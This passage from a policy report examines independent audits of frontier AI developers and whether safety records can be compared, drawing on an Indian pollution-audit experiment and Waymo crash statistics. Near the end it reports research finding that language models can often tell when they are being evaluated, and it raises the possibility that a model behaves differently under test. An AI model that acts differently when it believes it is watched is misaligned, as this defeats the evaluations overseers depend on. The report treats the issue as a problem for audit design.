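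METR wants future investigators to have much more access, including the ability to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of the report criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the NTSB has in crash investigations, and thought the law should require this after severe incidents.

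### Outside auditors in pledges and laws

In 2026, AI companies and state governments promised or required more outside checks. The table compares these plans with the Gujarat experiment and METR's investigation.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor sees | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | Central fund | The plant and its emissions | The plant and the regulator |
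| METR's investigation | OpenAI, by granting access | Nobody | Material available during six days at OpenAI | The public, with redactions |
| Embedded evaluators | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer | Roughly what employees see | Unclear, though evaluators would report incidents |
| White House accord | The developer | Presumably the developer | Safety controls, monitoring and detection | A committee of the developer's board |
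| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | The public, at least in summary |
| California AB 1405 | Depends on the law that requires the audit | Depends on that law | Depends on that law | The audited company |

Evaluators embedded in AI companies would see the most. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outsiders permanent, employee-like access. The team would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

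Evaluators who work at a company every day are much more likely to notice a concealed incident than auditors who visit three times a year. They are also more likely to make friends there and to see problems as its staff do. If the company can replace them at will, they have the same reason to be lenient that Gujarat's auditors had.

The White House accord of 29 September is much less specific. Six companies promised to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether their safety controls were working. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it doesn't establish a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing, and the companies are to develop standards together. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that it also doesn't define independence, conflicts of interest or who is qualified to do the work. One company could commission a thorough investigation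 and another a narrow one, and both would have kept their promise. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would probably benefit from stricter standards, but she seems right about the gap.

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Under SB 315, enacted in 2026, large developers must commission one every year from 2028. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer apart from the fee, and that the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor also sees unredacted versions of documents the developer has published, according to Wilson Sonsini.

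The ban on fees that depend on the result removes the most direct incentive to lie. But the developer still chooses next year's auditor, so a lenient auditor can hope to be rehired. Gujarat's original system had the same weakness, despite its certificates and three-year limit.

The public sees only a "high-level summary" of the Illinois audit, which the developer must publish within 30 days of receiving the report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Carahsoft, a technology supplier, says in its guide to the law that a redacted report must also go to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

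California's AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 together with SB 813, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version, describes minimum standards for audits that other state laws require. In the version that LegiPlex summarises, auditors would fund the registry through enrolment fees and deliver their reports to the company they audited. The state can use a registry to exclude dishonest auditors only after someone discovers their dishonesty.

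### Levels of assurance

The word "audited" covers many kinds of audit, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels to show readers how far they can rely on a given audit. The levels run from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checking that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. METR's six-day investigation would probably rank fairly low, and a well-run team of embedded evaluators could rank much higher.

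An audit's level of assurance can greatly affect how much a regulator should trust a clean report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three in ten developers are hiding a serious problem. If an audit finds such problems 30% of the time, there is still a 23% chance that a developer that passes is hiding one. If the audit finds them 90% of the time, the chance falls to 4%. A regulator could reasonably give more latitude to a developer that passed the more reliable audit than to one that passed the other.

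### Keeping auditors honest

Critics often object that thorough audits cost too much, especially for small developers. Desai warns that the expense could exclude these firms and suggests matching the requirements to the risk. That seems sensible, but very cheap audits can be worse than none because they make a bad record look good.

A well-paid auditor also has more to lose. Duflo and colleagues credit Becker and Stigler with the argument that higher pay makes people less corrupt if someone is supervising them. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year in profit from honest work. With a discount factor of 0.9, its future profits are worth $18 million. A developer offers it favours worth $3 million to overlook a problem. If a regulator rechecks 20% of findings and bans any auditor it catches lying, accepting the offer costs the auditor $3.6 million on average, so it refuses. If the regulator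 rechecks only 10%, the cost falls to $1.8 million and the auditor accepts. An auditor whose fee only covers its costs has no future profits to lose and will accept almost any offer.

Some evidence supports this combination of pay and supervision. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely.

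A second danger is that an honest auditor stops looking carefully. In Gujarat, an auditor who always wrote "compliant" would have been wrong for about 44% of readings, so repeat checks would soon have exposed the habit. But if AI auditors encounter serious problems in only 2% of audits, an auditor who always reports that everything is fine would be caught in only about one audit in 250, even if a fifth of audits were rechecked.

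Rahman, whose theory Duflo and colleagues also discuss, suggests secretly changing what the auditor is supposed to observe and checking whether the auditor reports the change. A regulator could have a developer place a fake incident in its logs in one audit out of ten. An auditor who wasn't looking would miss the fake incidents, and the regulator would know. This would be harder with embedded evaluators, who might hear about the test from colleagues.

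There may also be too few qualified auditors. The Gujarat experiment could assign plants at random because dozens of firms were available, with 42 taking part in the first year across the two systems. If only three organisations can audit a frontier developer, each will expect to audit the same companies repeatedly, and random assignment will do less to keep auditors independent. But scarcity also has an advantage, because an auditor with more work than it can handle doesn't need to please any particular client.

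The evidence is less clear on whether auditors can stay impartial when they work closely with a company. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that people deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to be impartial. But the Gujarat auditors changed their reports substantially when their incentives changed, so at least some of their bias was a response to money. They spent only about three days a year at each plant, so their behavior may be weak evidence about evaluators who share an office with the people they assess.

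Developers can also fairly object that a full public report might help attackers or competitors. But a regulator deciding how much latitude to give a developer can read the full report in confidence, and the public can get a summary with a statement like METR's about the redactions. This compromise fails if the developer also redacts the regulator's copy.

The objection that audits become form-filling applies strongly to SB 315. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as a check on whether the developer met its obligations under the law and has adequate internal controls for doing so. Those obligations include following a safety framework that the developer writes itself, so a company could pass more easily by making modest promises, even if its systems were more dangerous than those of a company with ambitious ones. Gujarat's auditors, by contrast, measured the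 pollution itself. The accountants' association AICPA and the company AIUC offer a joint service that comes closer to that, because it combines a conventional audit of controls with quarterly tests of AI agents, according to Desai.

Even an accurate audit is a formality if nobody acts on it. Plant owners in Gujarat once asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the regulator didn't follow up on the reports, and the regulator didn't follow up because it thought the reports were false. According to Carahsoft's guide, the maximum penalty under Illinois's SB 315 is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Delaying a model could easily cost a frontier developer more than that, so the fines alone are unlikely to make it fear a bad audit.

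## Whether safety records can be compared

Even if auditors confirm that two safety records are accurate, the better record may not belong to the safer developer. The records are comparable only if the developers count the same events, measure exposure in the same way, work in similar conditions and search equally hard for incidents. Otherwise a regulator might give more latitude to a developer that had easier work or didn't look very closely. Robotaxi records come closest to being comparable, because miles are a fairly good measure of exposure.

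### How much driving a clean record needs

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death. If its true rate is λ deaths per mile, the chance of such a clean run is about e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the fleet's true rate is therefore

upper bound ≈ 3/n

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016) applies this reasoning to self-driving cars. Traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. To measure a fatality rate of 1.09 to within 20%, researchers would need to observe 96 deaths over about 8.8 billion miles.

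Waymo has now driven far enough to pass the first of these tests, provided nobody has died. Waymo's *Safety Impact* page gives 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Waymo reports driving more than 4 million miles a week, so at that rate it would have passed 275 million in July.

But Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes, saying that it hasn't driven enough for a statistically significant result. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. Waymo's method counts crashes regardless of fault, so a company can lose a clean record over a crash it didn't cause. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) points out that the bell curve used in several industry estimates is inaccurate when there are so few crashes. The table uses the Poisson distribution, which is standard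 for counts of rare events.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 5 | 965 million |
| 10 | 1.6 billion |

The choice of benchmark matters too. The figure of 1.09 covers all American roads, but Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, which have fewer deaths per mile. Figures for four urban areas in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) imply that human drivers there were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles off the freeways. Against that benchmark, a fleet with no fatal crashes would need only about 136 million miles to show a significant difference. Human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles, so Waymo could claim a significant difference with one fatal crash but not with two.

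By the same rule, a frontier developer would need 300 years without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that it causes fewer than one a century.

### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Injuries are now common enough to compare. Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA and divides them by its driverless miles. For human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes and miles driven in the same counties. It counts the vehicles in those crashes, since both vehicles in a collision between two human drivers contribute miles. Counting crashes instead would understate the human rate by more than 40%.

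Waymo then adjusts the human crash rate in two ways. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. It also raises the rate for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them are not reported to police.

By this method, Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles up to June 2026, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The reduction for crashes that caused serious injury or death was 95%, up from the 94% Waymo reported for data up to March. Waymo's own researchers used similar methods in a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, and Waymo reports that it found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

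The 95% figure is based on only about three crashes for Waymo, when human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99% because of chance alone. Waymo counts a crash as serious only once a police report confirms the injury, so some recent crashes could be missing. Two more would lower the reduction to 91%. The rise from 94% seems to reflect more driving with no further confirmed serious crash, which is good news but doesn't show that the cars improved.

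Results for single cities can be even weaker evidence. Waymo's page shows a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 1.2 such crashes over the miles in the June update. A fleet with the same serious-crash rate as human drivers would have had about a 30% chance of having none over those miles.

### An independent check

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, read the reports on 736 crashes involving highly automated cars from 2021 to 2024. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, and judged that 22% were at least possibly reportable. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% below the human rate.

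That is almost the same as Waymo's 82%, but the two studies use very different human benchmarks. The table shows injury crashes per million miles for human drivers. The middle column shows the IIHS rate increased to account for unreported crashes, using Waymo's method.

| City | IIHS | IIHS, adjusted for unreported crashes | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
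| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

Unreported crashes explain almost all of the difference between the Waymo and IIHS benchmarks in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but not in San Francisco. Most of the remaining difference is probably due to geography, since IIHS uses the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo gives extra weight to the dense streets where it drives. Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco is 90% below the human rate on its own benchmark, and would be 64% below it on the adjusted IIHS benchmark. Waymo's weighting is fairer in principle, and the company publishes the data for others to check. Its injury rate is lower than that of human drivers on both benchmarks, but a regulator that required an 80% reduction, for example, would reach opposite decisions depending on which benchmark it used.

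Several other differences between Waymo and human drivers are hard to adjust for:

- **Roads:** almost half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also point to Waymo's reliance on urban roads that it has already mapped.
- **Empty cars:** 31 of the 64 Waymo cars carried nobody, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbags also fell by 82%.
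- **Human drivers:** the benchmark includes people who were drunk or looking at their phones. It shows how people drive on average, which is a lower standard than how well a careful person can drive.

None of these seems large enough to cancel Waymo's advantage. But the comparison took years of work, depended on Waymo's willingness to publish its mileage, and covers only the roads where Waymo drives.

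### Comparing one robotaxi company with another

A regulator deciding which company deserves more latitude needs to compare developers. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared Waymo and Cruise in San Francisco, where both had to report their miles to the California Public Utilities Commission. Waymo had driven about a million driverless miles and Cruise about three-quarters of a million. Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than the human benchmark, while Cruise had significantly more.

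In August 2023, the commission used the same sentence about a good safety record for both companies. Dividing crashes by miles, using figures the commission already collected, might have revealed a difference between them before Cruise's serious crash that October. The comparison is imperfect because Cruise at first carried paying passengers only late in the evening and the count includes very minor bumps, but it would still have been a useful warning.

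Nobody can do the same nationally, because companies must report their crashes to NHTSA but not their miles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says this makes it impossible to know how often other companies' vehicles crash. Companies also had to report almost any contact before June 2025, but since then they have had to report only crashes above a damage threshold similar to the one for police reports. A company's count could fall after that date without any improvement in safety.

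Companies also fill in the same federal form differently. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, analysed 2,450 incidents and found that Waymo entered "none" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Filtering the 2021 to 2024 reports for "none" would therefore return 455 incidents from Waymo and one from all other companies combined. Towing can also mislead as a measure of damage. Only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, and only the other vehicle in 159, even though the automated vehicle was usually stationary when hit. Jang attributes this to companies collecting any car that can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage.

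Jang had no data on miles driven, so could compare only the mix of crash types for automated vehicles and human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of automated vehicles' crashes than of human drivers' crashes, and in rear-end crashes automated vehicles were much less often the ones that hit the vehicle in front. But a company whose vehicles have a reassuring mix of crashes could still be crashing far too often.

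The companies write the crash descriptions themselves, which can also affect the results. Jang used an AI model to classify the descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle struck the other vehicle, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only 7 of them.

California's disengagement reports show that a safety record can mislead even when it includes miles driven. A disengagement happens when a test car's automation fails or its safety driver takes over for safety reasons, and companies that test in the state have had to report each one along with their miles. For 2019, Baidu reported six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, or one every 18,050 miles. Waymo reported one every 13,219 miles, but over 1.45 million miles. Because Baidu had only six disengagements, its true rate could have been anywhere from about one every 8,300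 miles to one every 49,000 miles, so its lead over Waymo may have been luck.

The companies also chose where to test and used their own judgement about which interventions to count. When a safety driver took over early to be careful, the company's record looked worse, even though the takeover might have prevented a crash and a regulator would want to reward such caution.

### Counting incidents at frontier developers

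Frontier AI developers have no agreed measure of use, comparable to miles driven for cars, for calculating incident rates. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes the AI Incident Database, which then contained more than 2,000 reports of harm. It and similar databases covered only tangible harm from deployed systems, not vulnerabilities or near misses. Engineers can learn from the failures in such a list, but it can't be used to compare rates of harm because it doesn't record how much each system is used. The most popular system will tend to have the most entries, partly because more people use it and partly because journalists write about it.

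Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers report incidents involving their AI agents.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 40 | 12 |
| Tasks run | 200 million | 20 million |
| Reported incidents per million tasks | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Share of incidents that the developer finds | 20% | 80% |
| Estimated true incidents | 200 | 15 |
| Estimated true incidents per million tasks | 1.00 | 0.75 |

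Developer B reports fewer incidents than developer A, but A reports only a third as many per task as B. B could still be the safer developer if it searches its logs much more thoroughly than A does, because it would then find a larger share of its incidents.

The developer that looks hardest for incidents finds and reports the most. A regulator that rewards low counts can therefore discourage the monitoring that makes systems safer. For example, the breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 dated back to April, and a company that hadn't reviewed its old tests might have had nothing to disclose.

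Differences in reporting are hard to interpret in the federal robotaxi data. In the IIHS study, 35% of the crashes Cruise reported were serious enough that a person might have reported them to the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Cruise may have had worse crashes, or it may have reported fewer of its minor ones.

Outsiders can estimate how many incidents a developer misses by searching part of its logs. If they find ten incidents and the developer already knew about only two, the developer probably finds about 20% of its incidents. With such small numbers, the true share could be from about 3% to 56%. The estimate will also be too high if some incidents are hard for everyone to find. Planting fake incidents in the logs, as one might to check auditors, would measure the share better.

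Tasks also vary much more than miles do. Suppose chatbots cause 0.1 incidents per million tasks and agents with access to other computers cause 5, whoever makes them. A developer whose agents do 2% of its tasks would have about 0.2 incidents per million overall, and one whose agents do 30% would have about 1.6, even though the two are equally safe at each kind of work. Regulators could avoid this problem by comparing agents with agents, much as Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same districts, but developers would have to publish separate usage figures for agents.

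### New versions and tests

Waymo combines miles from many versions of its software, explaining that smaller groups would give less reliable results. This is reasonable for measuring the overall effect of its service, but it can hide a bad update. If a new version had driven 5 million of the 271 million miles and had three times the injury rate of the other versions, the overall rate would have been less than 4% higher.

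Deciding which models to count is harder for frontier developers because new models can do things that earlier ones couldn't. Suppose a developer has run four models for 50 million tasks each without a serious incident. The upper bound on the rate of serious incidents is 0.015 per million tasks if the regulator pools all four models, and 0.06 if it counts only the newest. The next model will start with no record of its own. A regulator could give partial credit for older models that had similar safeguards and uses, as courts do with similar products, but nobody has shown how much credit would be right.

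Tests before release can solve several problems of comparison by giving every new model the same tasks in the same conditions. However, some models can recognise tests. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time. People did better, at about 92%, but the models were far above chance.

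A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would in real use. But if one model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test and another doesn't, their test results could rank them in the wrong order. A developer could check for this by comparing how often its model misbehaves in tests and in real use, which again requires good records of real use.

### What a safety index measures

Published rankings offer a simpler comparison. The best known is probably the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. An expert panel grades companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got C+, Google DeepMind got C, and xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek got D. Alibaba Cloud came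 last with D−. No company scored above D on existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity.

The index's experts look largely at what a company has published or promised, such as its safety framework and its protection for whistleblowers, and less at outcomes. The area called "current harms" comes nearest to measuring safety because it includes how models perform on benchmarks, but these are still tests rather than outcomes in actual use. The index doesn't adjust a company's number of incidents for how much people use its systems.

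Paperwork has some value, because a company without a plan for dangerous capabilities is less likely to handle them well. Grading disclosure also partly offsets the reporting paradox, since it gives companies some credit for openness. But we don't know how well the grades predict harm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the highest grades, and all three disclosed breaches the following summer. Meta, with a D, also disclosed one. The index may be a poor guide to safety, or companies that are good at disclosure may disclose more breaches.

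### What a comparable record would contain

Teoh and colleagues recommend specific changes to the federal crash data. They want one clearly marked main record for each crash, standard codes for damage, and the injury scale that police use. They also want every company to report its miles by month, place and type of operation. A similar record for frontier developers might include:

- **Incidents and near misses,** with one entry for each event and a shared scale of severity.
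- **Exposure,** such as tasks per month, divided by the kind of task and what the system had access to.
- **Human control,** including whether a person approved each action or the system worked alone.
- **Version,** meaning the model and the safeguards that were running at the time.
- **Detection,** such as the share of logs the developer checked, who noticed each incident and how many planted incidents the developer found.

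Developers may object that usage figures are commercially sensitive. Kolt and colleagues would send usage statistics only to governments, but would also share reports of incidents and near misses with other developers and independent experts. This protects trade secrets, but the experts can't calculate incident rates without the usage figures. Governments could reduce the problem by publishing the rates or giving usage in broad ranges.

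Near misses would give regulators many more events to compare, but they may be a poor guide to severe harm. Waymo's advantage over human drivers is 68% for crashes that someone might report to the police, about 82% for injuries and 95% for serious injuries. Using the minor crashes to predict the serious ones would have underestimated Waymo's safety. The same method could overestimate the safety of a developer that was good at preventing small mistakes but bad at preventing large ones.

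Even complete and accurate records would often not be enough to tell which of two developers is safer. Suppose one has 10 serious incidents and the other has 20 over the same number of identical tasks. If the two were equally safe, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide about 10% of the time. With only a few serious incidents a year, a regulator might have to treat the two developers alike for several years, even if one was twice as safe.
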